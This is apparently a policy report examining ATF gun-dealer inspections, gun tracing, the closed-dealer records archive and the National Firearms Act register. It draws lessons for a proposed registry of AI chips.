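ATF tries to concentrate its inspections on dealers who seem risky, so the others wait even longer on average. It would have to roughly triple its inspections to meet its own goal, and make about nine times as many as it does now to reach the legal limit.

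The number of inspections has roughly followed the number of investigators. In fiscal year 2024, ATF had 857 investigators, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2025), and made 9,696 compliance inspections, according to its *Firearms Compliance Inspection Results*. In fiscal 2025, it had 722 investigators and made 8,472 inspections, according to the next edition of the *Fact Sheet*. Each investigator averaged 11.3 inspections in the first year and 11.7 in the second. At the 2025 pace, ATF would need more than 6,000 investigators to inspect every licensee once a year, excluding collectors, whom it seldom inspects.

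Twelve inspections a year is a low number for a full-time job, but inspectors also have other work, some of it with legal deadlines. ATF must decide on a licence application within 60 days, and the applicant can sue if it doesn't. Its policy is to visit the premises before deciding. In fiscal 2021, it made more than twice as many of these visits as compliance inspections.

ATF's investigators also inspect businesses that make, sell or use explosives, and the law requires ATF to inspect these licensees at least once every three years. For gun dealers, the law sets a maximum number of inspections but no minimum. In fiscal 2025, ATF made 3,304 explosives compliance inspections, equal to 37 percent of the 8,955 licences and permits, which is close to the rate needed for a three-year cycle. Its gun inspections equalled 11 percent of the licences held by anyone other than a collector, far below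 that rate.

This matters for chips because even if Congress gave a chip regulator unlimited inspection rights, the regulator could still make very few visits if its budget was small or its other duties had firmer deadlines.

### The Inspector General's audit

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) provides the most detailed evidence on gun-dealer inspections. It examined data from October 2010 to February 2022 and found that ATF had missed its three-year inspection goal, as the office's 2004 and 2013 reviews had also found.

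Of 76,164 active licensees in the data, 2,275 had gone more than a decade without an inspection. ATF had visited 58 percent of the licensees only once in the period the data covered, and most of those visits were not compliance inspections. Many were probably visits made before the business received its licence. Only a third of 55,239 new licensees had later received a compliance inspection. Even dealers with two or more compliance inspections had gone an average of about three and a half years between them.

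ATF blamed a lack of resources and growth in gun sales, which gave inspectors more stock and paperwork to check. The auditors found problems with how ATF chose dealers to inspect and with what it did after inspections. They did not assess whether it had enough staff.

When inspectors find serious violations, or a dealer seems unwilling or unable to correct them, ATF may schedule a "recall" inspection. The twelve-month limit does restrict these visits. ATF's policy is to schedule them within two years after the law next allows an inspection, so a dealer with serious violations could go three years between inspections. ATF failed to complete on schedule 56 percent of the recall inspections that the auditors looked at.

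ATF also asks each of its 25 field divisions to pick four high-risk dealers a year to inspect, using signs such as how many crime guns police have traced to the shop. It completed 91 percent of these inspections and found violations in 76 percent of those it completed, compared with 33 percent of all inspections. This suggests the selection worked fairly well. But ATF had never checked whether it did, and its officials told the auditors they considered the warning signs self-evident.

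Very few inspections lead to a dealer losing its licence. ATF completed 111,077 compliance inspections in the period and recommended 589 revocations, or 0.53 percent. Inspectors had cited 23,124 licensees for violations serious enough to justify revocation, and ATF recommended it for only 2.3 percent of them.

The decisions also looked inconsistent. The auditors compared three dealers who had failed to run background checks, each at a first compliance inspection. ATF sent a warning letter to the dealer who had missed four checks, held a warning meeting with the dealer who had missed nine, and recommended revoking the licence of the dealer who had missed one. The auditors also looked at 214 dealers who had been caught in at least two separate inspections selling guns to people barred from having them. ATF recommended revoking 15 of those licences.

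The legal limit had little to do with some of these failures. At one shop, inspectors found three sales to prohibited buyers in 2012 and two more in 2013. ATF did not inspect the shop again until 2016, though the limit allowed an inspection every twelve months. It found another such sale that year and still did not recommend revoking the shop's license.

These figures do not prove that ATF was too lenient. The law allows revocation only for wilful violations, and the data did not show which violations were wilful. In some cases the dealer had fixed the problem, for example by dismissing the employee responsible. The pandemic also disrupted inspections in the last two years. Still, it is hard to believe that dealers broke the most serious rules innocently in nearly 98 percent of cases. The auditors warned that dealers might conclude that ATF tolerated some violations, or that its penalties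 were unpredictable and unfair.

Regular inspections can also miss important facts. ATF inspected one dealer in 2013, 2015 and 2017 and found violations every time. In October 2018 the dealer's landlord contacted ATF after evicting the business. The dealer had left behind 53 unregistered machine guns or unmarked receivers (the main body of a gun). ATF might not have found them if the landlord hadn't called.

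### Zero tolerance and its repeal

In June 2021 the Biden administration announced a "zero tolerance" policy for dealers who wilfully sold to a prohibited person, failed to run a background check, falsified records, ignored a trace request, or refused an inspection. ATF already treated all five violations as possible grounds for revoking a dealer's licence, but it now told its staff to begin revocation proceedings when they found one.

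The number of cases rose sharply once ATF put the policy into its internal rules in January 2022. Notices to dealers went from 30 in 2021 to 152 in 2022 and 377 in 2024, according to ATF's proposed rule. Revocations went from 27 in 2021 to 195 in 2024. Congress had not changed the law. The administration used powers that ATF already had, and inspectors were still visiting only a small share of dealers.

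Dealers said that ATF was punishing clerical errors. An industry article, The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy*, argued that inspectors used to treat a transposed serial number or a missing date as a minor error to correct. Under the Trump administration, ATF came to agree, and it now says that the zero-tolerance policy in practice punished dealers for negligence, even though Congress had tried to prevent such punishment in 1986. But even in 2024, only about 2 percent of inspections led to revocation. The policy may have frightened dealers more than that number suggests, because a dealer who loses the licence can lose the business.

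ATF announced the policy's repeal on 7 April 2025 and issued replacement rules on 6 May, according to *ATF Changes in 2025* (2025), a guide from FastBound, which sells record-keeping software to dealers. Dealers who lost or surrendered their licences under the old policy can now reapply, and ATF says it gives less weight to "immaterial paperwork errors". In fiscal 2025 inspectors recommended 83 revocations, down from 195. Warning meetings rose from 214 to 547, so ATF apparently still confronted many dealers but took away fewer licences. Inspectors found violations in 44 percent of the shops they visited, according to *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, an article in The Smoking Gun, a website run by Everytown.

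The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would also have eliminated 541 of the 811 ATF investigators who inspect dealers, as Billings (2025) reported for a gun-enthusiast website. The remaining 270, working at the 2025 pace, could inspect each licensee about once in 25 years. The proposal would have cut ATF's total funding from about $1.6 billion to $1.2 billion but left most of its criminal agents in place, according to Bearing Arms' *ATF Budget Good News for Gun Store Owners?* (2025). Losing that many investigators would restrict inspections much more than the 1986 Act does, without Congress having to amend any gun law.

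Even the gun industry's trade association had doubts about cutting investigators. The Smoking Gun's *ATF Investigations Plummet Amid Immigration Crackdown* quotes the association as suggesting that the cuts "might be better done with a scalpel". Dealers depend on the same investigators to approve new licences, which may explain why the industry did not want to lose most of them.

States may not make up the difference. A New York State Police spokesman told New York Focus (*‘Consequences Will Be Lethal’*, 2025) that troopers had no power to penalise dealers and that cuts at ATF would not change how they monitored shops. The year before, troopers had monitored just under 10 percent of the state's 1,442 licensed dealers.

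In April 2026 the Justice Department announced 34 proposed and final rules to loosen gun regulation. The acting Attorney General said they would prevent confusion that had led to "inconsistent and sometimes unfair enforcement", according to The Washington Times (2026). One proposal, published in May, would make the standard for revoking a dealer's license match the criminal standard. ATF would have to show that the dealer actually knew the conduct was unlawful or deliberately avoided finding out. An owner would be responsible for an employee's violation only if the owner learned of it and then covered it up or failed to deal with it.

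ATF estimates that the change would save dealers $237,300 a year, from 113 fewer hearings at $2,100 each in legal fees. That is tiny for an industry of tens of thousands of licensed businesses, though it excludes the value of a licence to a dealer who keeps it. ATF concedes that some of the roughly 150 dealers a year who had been losing their licences might keep breaking the rules, but calls the risk to public safety speculative. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on Licensee Violations of the Gun Control Act* (2026) argues that the proposal misreads the law and would endanger the public. According to Knighton's *Cekada* (2026), ATF director Robert Cekada said after the November 2026 midterm elections that the agency's policies would not change.

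### Arguments for keeping or repealing the limit

The limit can protect individual dealers from being singled out, even though ATF almost never reaches it. ATF visits 11 percent of shops a year, but it could still send inspectors to one unpopular dealer every month if the law allowed it.

Repeated inspections would usually find violations. ATF counts each error on a form as a separate violation, and the three dealers whose background-check failures the auditors compared had between 475 and 1,282 violations each. Inspectors could therefore build a record against almost any shop with a lot of paperwork by visiting it repeatedly. Repeated inspections would also be hardest on small shops. A full inspection can take a week or more, and it is easier for a large chain to spare an employee to help the inspectors than for an owner who works alone to find the time.

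The limit is a fairly crude protection against this, because it gives a dealer with a thousand errors the same twelve months as a dealer with a perfect record. A dishonest dealer also knows when a routine inspection can't happen. Inspectors can still visit for a trace or a criminal investigation, but those usually depend on police finding a gun or having a suspect, and by then the dealer may have sold many more guns.

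Supporters of more inspections can point to cases like the one in *Trafficking Spotlight* (O'Donnell, 2026), also on Everytown's website. In July 2025, a routine inspection of a shop in Cave Junction, Oregon, revealed that five people, often using the same address, had bought at least 146 guns in just over a year. One of them had spent more than $56,000 on 91 guns. The case is good evidence that routine inspections can find trafficking that a shop's staff have missed or ignored, but it is weaker evidence against the twelve-month limit, unless an earlier inspection had used up the one allowed in that period.

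H.R. 2618, a pending House bill, would change most of the rules described here. It would amend the clause containing the twelve-month limit, require an inspection of every ordinary dealer at least once every five years, and subject high-risk dealers to closer supervision. Inspectors would have to return within 180 days of finding a violation. Dealers would have to count their stock every quarter, and the maximum sentence for false records would go back up to five years. ATF could also suspend licences and impose fines, which would give it penalties between a warning and revocation.

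The bill would authorise 650 more investigators, in addition to the 722 that ATF had in 2025. If the new investigators worked at the same pace as the existing ones, the combined staff could make about 16,000 inspections a year, enough to visit each licensee other than collectors roughly once in five years. But if 44 percent of inspections found violations and each of those required a full second visit, the interval would grow to about seven years. Follow-up visits could be shorter than full inspections, so the interval might be less than that. The bill would also let ATF hire any further staff it needed to carry out the new duties, if Congress paid for them.

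Besides reforming inspections, H.R. 2618 would have ATF build searchable electronic databases of the records that dealers submit. Officials would need a warrant to search them by a person's name, but many gun owners would probably still call the databases a registry and therefore oppose the whole bill, including the inspection reforms.

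## Tracing guns without a registry

When police recover a gun and want to know who bought it, ATF has no central list to check. It has to ask the companies that handled the gun, one after another, until it reaches the shop that sold it. This is slow, and about a quarter of attempts don't find a buyer. ATF also relies increasingly on its archive of closed dealers' records in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Gun-rights groups call the archive an illegal registry, so banning a registry has not ended the argument about whether one exists.

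### From serial number to first buyer

*Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives the clearest account of a trace. Police send ATF's National Tracing Center a description of the gun, including its maker and serial number. Software checks whether the gun is already in ATF's own systems, for instance because a dealer reported selling it to someone who bought several handguns that week. If it is, the trace can end there.

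Otherwise an analyst calls the manufacturer and asks where the gun went. The manufacturer might name a wholesaler, and the wholesaler might name a shop. Each has 24 hours to answer. The shop looks up the serial number in its books and finds the Form 4473 on which the first buyer gave a name and address. ATF passes these on to the police.

The center conducted 614,995 traces in fiscal year 2024 and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Some of the others failed because the police description was too vague or because a dealer had lost or destroyed the record. An analyst has nothing to start from when a privately made gun has no serial number.

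Even a successful trace may lead to somebody who sold the gun years ago. The trace normally stops at the first retail buyer, and federal law does not require private sellers to keep records. Traces are therefore most useful when a gun moves quickly from a shop to a crime. Of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021, half were recovered within about three and a half years (1,293 days) of sale. The share recovered within a year of sale rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 32 percent in 2021.

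Some large manufacturers were getting more than 100 trace requests a day, and in 1995 ATF set up a system called Access 2000 to spare them the phone calls. A participating company loads its sales records onto a server in its own building. ATF's analysts can search that server only by exact serial number, and the company can withdraw its records at any time. By 2016, 35 companies had joined, with about 290 million guns in their records. ATF used the system in 35 percent of the traces it completed in fiscal 2015. The records mostly show which wholesaler or shop received a gun and rarely name a consumer.

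Nvidia and the server builders could offer a chip regulator something similar. Customs officers who seized a smuggled chip could then learn within minutes who first bought it.

### When the shop has closed

ATF can't call a closed dealer to trace a gun, so it relies on the records that the 1986 Act requires dealers to hand over when they go out of business. The bill the Senate passed would have barred the government from storing these records centrally or entering them into a computer, but Congress dropped that restriction from the final version.

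Congress did restrict how ATF may search the archive. A clause in the spending law for 1997, which the 2012 law made permanent, forbids ATF to retrieve closed dealers' records electronically "by name or personal identification code".

ATF complies with the registry ban by making the records hard to search. Staff scan paper records as images and do not run text-recognition software on them. When a dealer sends a hard drive of electronic records, ATF converts those into unsearchable images too. Staff label each batch with the dealer's licence number and a starting date. To trace a gun, an analyst opens the dealer's records, guesses which months to check and reads through the pages until they find the gun's entry. Staff told GAO that this sometimes meant reading thousands of pages.

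GAO found in 2016 that ATF had indexed only about 1 percent of the archive's records by serial number. Gun-control advocates sometimes make the archive sound easier to use than it is. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons 2026), an article on Everytown's website The Smoking Gun, describes the records as searchable by serial number.

The archive grew from 297 million images in May 2016 to about 1.3 billion in June 2025. By then ATF was receiving some 6.8 million records a month, up from 1.9 million in 2016. ATF used the archive in 36 percent of the traces it completed in fiscal 2015. That share had risen to 46 percent by 2023, according to Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026).

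This growth is a side effect of relying on dealers' own records. Most dealers eventually close, and many leave no successor, so more and more of the records end up with the government. Meanwhile, police requests to trace guns recovered in the United States rose 52 percent between 2017 and 2023. Congress's refusal to let ATF build a central file of gun sales did not reduce the need for the information, and ATF now meets much of that need from a central archive that it has to keep inconvenient to use.

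### Whether the archive is a registry

Gun Owners of America, a harder-line rival of the NRA, says the archive is an illegal registry whose name search is only switched off. Some Republicans in Congress have repeated the accusation. According to Knighton (2026), in *Risch Wants DOJ to Investigate ATF's 'Illegal Gun Registry'*, Senator James Risch of Idaho asked the Justice Department to investigate in September 2026. A week later Vespa (2026), in *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun Database Right Now*, reported that a House Republican was questioning ATF about 1.4 billion records.

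ATF denies the charge. Its director, Robert Cekada, told the Senate in 2026 that the records "are not organized as a comprehensive registry of firearms or firearm owners", as quoted by Everytown.

The archive does not fit the definition of a registry used here for chips. It covers only dealers who have closed, mostly records first buyers, and is not updated when they sell the gun or die. The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of guns or owners, because one image can show several guns and one gun can take up several images. ATF told GAO that it did not know how many guns the archive covered.

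ATF has never made the text index it would need to search its paper records by name, so "switched off" is not quite accurate for those records. But making an index would be an ordinary computing job, because the scanned images contain the names and software that reads scanned forms is cheap and widely available. Some of the records were already searchable when they arrived. Gun owners' main protection is a clause in a spending law and ATF's willingness to obey it, so their view of the archive depends a lot on whether they trust ATF.

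In a 2016 audit requested by Republicans in Congress, GAO found that ATF had 25 data systems related to firearms, 16 of which contained information about retail buyers. GAO examined four closely to see whether they broke the spending ban on centralizing dealers' records.

The auditors concluded that the image archive did not violate the spending ban, because the ban did not rule out every system that brings records together. They asked whether a system served a duty that Congress had given ATF, and whether ATF had gathered more than that duty required. The archive passed because Congress had ordered dealers that close to send in their records, and ATF had kept buyers' names unsearchable. Congress confirmed the duty in 1986, when the ban was already in force, and its spending committees supported ATF's move to digital images in 2004 and 2005. These actions support the auditors' reading, though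 a stricter reader could object that the ban itself contains no exception for useful systems.

Access 2000 was legal for companies still in business, but ATF broke the ban by keeping searchable sales data from companies that had closed. Eight participating companies closed between 2000 and 2012, and ATF put their data on a single server at the tracing center in Martinsburg, where it stayed until March 2016. ATF could lawfully search the data on a company's own premises or store the same information as images. It could not keep a searchable copy at the tracing center, because Access 2000 existed to help working companies answer trace requests and no law authorised ATF to use it for closed ones.

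ATF also keeps a list of guns that its agents suspect are involved in crime but police have not yet recovered. GAO found the list generally lawful, except for records from a regional program that ran from 2007 to 2009. ATF did not delete those records until 2016. A software fault also let agents see more information about buyers than ATF's policy allowed.

The fourth system holds dealers' reports of customers who bought several guns at once. It complied with the spending ban, but ATF had broken its own policy of deleting a buyer's name after two years if police had not traced the gun. More than 10,000 names that should have been deleted were still in the system. Even when ATF deleted a name on time, it kept a scan of the original report, which staff at the tracing center could read.

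People on both sides of the dispute cite this audit. ATF notes that the auditors found its archive lawful. Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the Republicans who requested the audit, later wrote to GAO that it had revealed "numerous instances" of ATF failing to comply. Both descriptions are accurate. The violations involved far fewer records than the archive holds, and nothing in the audit suggests that ATF was secretly assembling a list of gun owners. But one violation lasted about 16 years, and ATF corrected it only while the auditors were examining its systems. A gun owner could reasonably conclude that ATF's promises about data need outside checking.

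### Letters to selected dealers

ATF can also get records from dealers who are still in business. The 1986 Act lets it demand information by letter, and it has used this power to create three standing programs.

ATF sends Demand Letter 1 to dealers who do not answer trace requests within 24 hours. It sent Demand Letter 2 to dealers who had at least ten guns traced to them in the previous year, each recovered within three years of its sale. These dealers had to report the used guns they handled. Their reports fill a gap in ordinary tracing. If somebody buys a new gun and sells it to a pawnshop ten years later, and a criminal then buys it there, the manufacturer's records lead only to the original buyer. A report from the pawnshop lets ATF start from the later sale.

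Since 2011, ATF's Demand Letter 3 has required dealers and pawnbrokers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who buys two or more semi-automatic rifles of certain kinds within five business days. ATF wanted the reports to help it catch people smuggling guns to Mexico. Republicans have tried to end this rule through spending bills.

Dealers sued over all three letters, arguing that ATF was building a registry piece by piece, and lost in every federal appeals court that ruled on them. In RSM v. Buckles (2001), the Fourth Circuit said that the registry ban in section 926(a) covers only rules and regulations, and that a letter is neither. The same court upheld the letter on used guns in Blaustein & Reich v. Buckles (2004), as did the Ninth Circuit in J&G Sales v. Truscott (2007). The gun industry's trade association challenged the rifle letter in National Shooting Sports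 Foundation v. Jones (2013). The D.C. Circuit thought the letter was far from creating a national registry, because it reached only about 7 percent of the country's dealers and covered only some of their sales. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits later upheld the rifle letter as well.

The letters survived partly because they were narrow. In Demand Letter 2, ATF asked for descriptions of guns but not customers' names, much like the quarterly reports it had proposed in 1978, but it sent the letter only to dealers with many recent traces. If ATF sent the same letter to every dealer, it would have much more trouble distinguishing the request from the 1978 plan, which Congress blocked.

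An administration can also stop sending the letters without changing the law. Everytown says it has an internal ATF email from May 2025 suspending Demand Letter 2 indefinitely. Everytown credits the program with 190,598 completed traces, or 2.5 percent of the total. It dates these traces to 2020 and 2021, but ATF conducted about a million traces in those two fiscal years, so the share would be about 19 percent. The 2.5 percent figure fits much better if the count goes back to 2000, when the program began.

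### Who may see the results

Traces create central records about gun owners. ATF keeps the result of each trace, and between 2017 and 2023 it linked about 2.3 million recovered guns to a known buyer. Through the Tiahrt Amendment, a set of clauses in spending laws, Congress has restricted what ATF can do with this information.

The amendment generally prohibits ATF from releasing trace data, in addition to its clauses on background-check records and dealers' inventories, as NRA-ILA's *New ATF Director Tells Congress Agency Committed to Rebuilding Trust* (2026) explains. Police and prosecutors can still get the data for criminal investigations, and ATF can publish statistics. But plaintiffs suing a gun maker or dealer cannot subpoena the data from ATF, and outside researchers cannot study individual traces.

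Supporters see the amendment as protection against the gradual creation of a federal registry, while opponents say it hampers efforts to stop trafficking, according to the website Legis1. The amendment probably does more to protect gun businesses than gun owners. A list of the shops whose guns most often turn up at crime scenes would embarrass those shops, and ATF could publish it without naming any customers.

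A House subcommittee held a hearing on the amendment on 14 May 2026. Its Republican chairman, Clay Higgins, accused ATF of a history of abusing the amendment, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment*. But the committee's summary, *Second Amendment Must be Safeguarded Against Overreach* (2026), said the agency's new leaders had been working to rebuild trust.

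### The plan to destroy old records

A week before that hearing, ATF had proposed destroying many of the records it uses to trace guns. From 1985 until 2022, dealers could discard sales records after 20 years. The Biden administration then told them to keep all records until they closed. Under the proposal of 6 May 2026, dealers could again discard most records after 20 years, or possibly 30. ATF, which now keeps closed dealers' records indefinitely, would have to destroy most of them 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It would keep records of what manufacturers made and importers brought in, since these rarely show who owns a gun.

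ATF is offering to destroy part of an archive, partly because many gun owners believe the archive is unlawful, although government auditors found otherwise. ATF hopes to "alleviate concerns that ATF might have established or will establish a registry". Its practical reasons are that storage costs dealers money and that police need old records less than they used to.

The argument that police need old records less is weaker than it looks. Old records do account for a falling share of successful traces, but only because the total has more than doubled since 2015. The number of traces that use them has stayed near 50,000 a year:

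| Fiscal year | Traces that identified a buyer | Traces using records over 20 years old | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 218,806 | 55,036 | 25% |
| 2018 | 296,135 | 59,327 | 20% |
| 2021 | 394,658 | 47,040 | 12% |
| 2024 | 464,325 | 49,920 | 11% |
| 2025 | 477,401 | 50,972 | 11% |

The number using records over 30 years old actually rose, from 23,135 in 2015 to 29,377 in 2024.

The 2025 row corrects an apparent mistake by ATF. ATF's table lists 24,885 traces that used records over 20 years old that year, which would mean that their use had halved since 2024. But ATF also reports that 426,429 of the year's 477,401 successful traces used newer records, which leaves 50,972 that used older ones. It also counts 50,869 traces in 2025 that used closed dealers' records over 20 years old, which is impossible if the total was 24,885. ATF seems to have entered the figure for the first half of fiscal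 2026, since the same subtraction for that period (228,812 minus 203,927) gives exactly 24,885.

ATF also seems to understate the advantage of keeping records for 30 years instead of 20. It says records up to 30 years old made almost 10,000 additional traces possible in 2024, but that number covers only records 25 to 30 years old. Adding records 20 to 25 years old brings the total to 20,543.

NRA-ILA defends the plan by noting that before 2022 dealers had to keep sales forms for only 20 years. That rule did little visible harm to tracing. In fiscal 2021, only 1,349 of 528,058 traces failed because a dealer had destroyed a record more than 20 years old. But ATF was keeping its own archive indefinitely then too, and that archive holds nearly all the useful old records. In 2024, 48,319 of the 49,920 traces that used records over 20 years old drew on closed dealers' records. Bringing back the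 old rule for dealers would harm tracing much less than destroying ATF's copies.

ATF estimates that about 50,000 traces a year would fail under a 20-year limit and 29,000 under a 30-year limit. The losses would probably be smaller at first, because ATF counts the years from when it receives a record. If a shop sold a gun in 1995 and closed in 2015, ATF could keep the record until 2035 even under the 20-year limit.

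Everytown argues that ATF's estimate is too low and that the real figure could exceed 67,000 a year. It reaches that number by applying 12.9 percent, the share of traced guns sold more than 20 years before police recovered them, to all trace requests. But ATF calculated that share only from guns it had traced to a buyer, and destroying records can't affect a trace that would have failed anyway. Applying the share to the 2.3 million guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023 gives about 42,500 a year.

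Everytown's other objections are stronger. ATF did not estimate in dollars what dealers would save, and conceded that the benefit was of "unknown magnitude". Only 17 percent of the licensees ATF looked at had held a licence for 20 years, so few could have records old enough to throw away. Everytown also says ATF is inconsistent because it dismisses old records on the grounds that so many guns have been resold, yet it suspended the program that helped it trace resold guns. Finally, if a future administration restored the old rule, it could not recover the records that dealers had already thrown away.

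That last point would appeal to people who fear a registry, because a later government could not search records that no longer exist. In their view, this protection is worth losing some traces because it doesn't depend on trusting ATF. But the proposal would protect them rather poorly, since it would leave the newest records in place, and those are the most likely to show who owns a gun today.

The public could comment on the proposal until 4 August 2026, and ATF had apparently not made it final by 18 November, when a House subcommittee questioned the agency again. In a summary carried by Targeted News Service, the committee said ATF must ensure that its record-keeping policies do not violate Second Amendment rights. Risch and the House Republican had also complained months after ATF offered to destroy old records, so the offer has not settled the dispute. A pending House bill, H.R. 563,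 would make ATF destroy every closed dealer's records, including the newest. ATF used those records to complete 303,752 traces in 2023.

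## The National Firearms Act register: a federal gun registry that exists

The federal government has kept a central registry of some weapons since 1934, and the later ban on registering ordinary guns never applied to it. The National Firearms Act of 1934 (the 1934 Act) covers machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a mix of disguised or easily hidden guns called "any other weapons". In October 2026 the Justice Department stopped enforcing registration for most of these categories. The system was still working, and was busier than the year before, but Congress had removed most of the tax that gave it its legal basis, and an administration that disliked the rules chose not to defend them on appeal.

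### How a weapon gets onto the register

Congress passed the 1934 Act after years of gang violence. Giffords' *Reform the NFA determination process* (2020) quotes Representative Robert Doughton telling the House that the country had been "at the mercy of gangsters, racketeers, and professional criminals". Congress taxed the weapons rather than banning them, charging $200 each time somebody made or transferred one. That was roughly the price of a new Thompson submachine gun, and equals nearly $5,000 today. Congress never raised the tax, so by the 2020s it was more of a nuisance than a deterrent.

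A commercial manufacturer must register each weapon it makes. A private person who wants to build one must apply to ATF, supply fingerprints and a photograph, and wait for approval, according to a proposed ATF rule in the Federal Register. ATF must refuse if the applicant could not lawfully have the weapon. To sell a registered weapon, the owner must send ATF a form naming the buyer and wait for approval before handing over the weapon. ATF then records the buyer as the new owner in the register. Owners also need ATF's permission to take some of these weapons, including short-barreled rifles, to another state.

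The register therefore includes almost everything in the chip proposals: a serial number, a current owner, an address, and an update at every sale.

In 2021 ATF counted more than 3 million destructive devices on the register, about 2.7 million silencers, 740,000 machine guns, 530,000 short-barreled rifles and 160,000 short-barreled shotguns. Police forces and licensed businesses hold many of the machine guns. Private citizens can own only about 176,000 of them, according to figures ATF released in 2016. The number of silencers rose after 2021 to roughly 6.9 million by October 2026, according to *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article on Everytown's website The Smoking Gun.

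### Why the register leaves out handguns

The first version of the 1934 bill also covered pistols and revolvers, which criminals used far more often than machine guns. The NRA and other groups objected that millions of honest owners would have to pay a tax and register with the government. The bill's supporters removed handguns so that the rest of the bill could pass.

The drafters had included short-barreled rifles and shotguns largely to stop people from getting around the handgun rules by sawing down a long gun. Without the handgun rules, the law required federal registration for a rifle with a barrel under 16 inches but not for a pistol, which is easier to hide. The Justice Department still told a court in 2025 that Congress had targeted "particularly dangerous and easily concealable weapons", in a filing quoted by Everytown, Brady and Giffords (2026).

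Dropping handguns probably let the register survive, but it also made the register no help in most gun crimes. A chip registry might lose less by exempting small owners, since a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place.

### When registering means confessing

In Haynes v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court dealt with a serious flaw in the original law. The law required people who possessed one of these weapons to register it, unless they had acquired it by a lawful transfer or had lawfully made or imported it. Almost everyone who still had to register was therefore holding an illegal weapon. Registering meant giving the government their name, their address and an admission of a crime, but failing to register was another crime.

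Haynes was convicted of possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination gave him a full defence. The Court left the register in place, but the government could no longer punish the people it most wanted to punish if they claimed this protection.

Congress fixed the law within the year, in the Gun Control Act of 1968. It moved the duty to register from people who already had weapons to those who made, imported or transferred them. It barred prosecutors from using what people wrote on the forms as evidence of earlier offences. It also gave people with unregistered weapons a one-month amnesty to register them. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in United States v. Freed (1971).

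A chip registry would face the same problem if it began by requiring owners to declare their chips. Some owners might have bought stolen chips or used their chips for a forbidden training run, and those are the ones a regulator would most want to find. The government could promise not to use the declarations against the owners, as Congress did in 1968. It could also register chips at the factory, as Shavit proposed, before anyone has done anything illegal with them. A registry that starts later would depend more on declarations, because more chips would already be in circulation.

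The constitutional problem is smaller for AI chips, because companies own most of them and American courts do not let corporations claim the privilege against self-incrimination. The practical problem remains that a company with something to hide would prefer not to declare it.

### The 1986 machine-gun freeze

Opponents of the 1986 Act failed to stop it, but won an amendment that froze the number of machine guns in private hands. The amendment made it illegal for civilians to own or transfer a machine gun unless somebody lawfully possessed it before the Act took effect on 19 May 1986. ATF's *Questions and Answers* confirms that a gun on the register by that date can still change hands with ATF's approval. States can register newer weapons for official use, but ATF will approve their transfer only to another government agency.

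The register made this freeze fairly easy to enforce. If police find a machine gun in somebody's house, they can ask ATF whether it is registered instead of working out when it was made. There was no federal list of existing assault weapons when Congress banned new ones in 1994 and exempted those already made. The machine-gun register also let Congress restrict the weapons without collecting any, because the government could tell lawful old guns from unlawful new ones.

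The freeze is much less effective against guns that never enter the lawful market. *Firearms*, a guide for Congress (Cohen and Long, 2025), describes small devices that turn a semi-automatic rifle or a Glock pistol into a machine gun. The law counts each device as a machine gun, so owning one is generally illegal, but people who make them secretly won't register them.

Opponents of registration see 1986 as the obvious example of what they had warned about. Owners registered their machine guns under a law that taxed them, and Congress later used the same register to close the market. The opponents are right that the register made this easier, since the closure would have been far harder to police without it. Convergence Analysis made a similar point about chips, noting that a registry would make later restrictions more feasible.

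The case for a slippery slope is weaker. Fifty-two years passed between the register and the freeze, and the freeze covered only machine guns. Registration had also made it possible to restrict silencers and short-barreled guns, which had been on the register just as long, but Congress never froze them. The government did not confiscate the registered machine guns, and scarcity has since pushed their prices into the tens of thousands of dollars.

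That might not reassure somebody deciding whether to register now. A gun owner in 1970 could not have known which categories Congress would leave alone. Chip owners would have more reason to expect restrictions, because several proponents of a registry openly present it as a step towards restrictions.

### From a zero tax to non-enforcement

In 2025 the House voted to remove silencers from the 1934 Act. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this did not belong in a budget bill, so Congress cut the tax to zero instead. The cut took effect on 1 January 2026 and applied to silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapons". Congress kept the forms, fingerprint cards, register and felony penalties (Washington Examiner, *Congress zeroed out the gun tax*).

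This created a legal problem, because the Supreme Court had upheld the 1934 Act in Sonzinsky v. United States (1937) as an exercise of Congress's power to tax. Gun groups, silencer sellers and 15 states including Kansas sued, arguing that without a tax, Congress had no power to enforce rules designed to help collect one. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, objected to citizens having to "ask for permission before putting an accessory on their firearm" (Kansas Attorney General, *Kansas, 14 states win major federal court victory*, 2026).

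The Trump administration defended registration at first. The Buckeye Firearms Association's *DOJ defends federal firearms registration in NRA challenge to National Firearms Act* reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department argued in a parallel case, Brown v. ATF, that the rules were still valid under the taxing power. The department also relied on Congress's powers to regulate commerce and to pass laws that help carry out its other powers.

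Meanwhile, ATF was moving to ease the rules, and it released a package of changes in April 2026. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a law firm's summary, lists plans to let owners take a short-barreled rifle to another state for up to a year without the usual form, let married couples register weapons jointly, and stop sending copies of applications to local police. A July proposal dealt with weapons left over from government contracts. States that opposed the proposal called registration the "load-bearing wall" of the 1934 Act in a letter published by the California Attorney General (2026).

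On 5 August 2026, Judge James Hendrix in Texas ruled for the plaintiffs in Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF. He held that a tax that raises no revenue could not justify the registration rules, and he rejected the government's other arguments for them. He did not decide whether registration violates the Second Amendment, because the plaintiffs had abandoned that claim, according to The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026).

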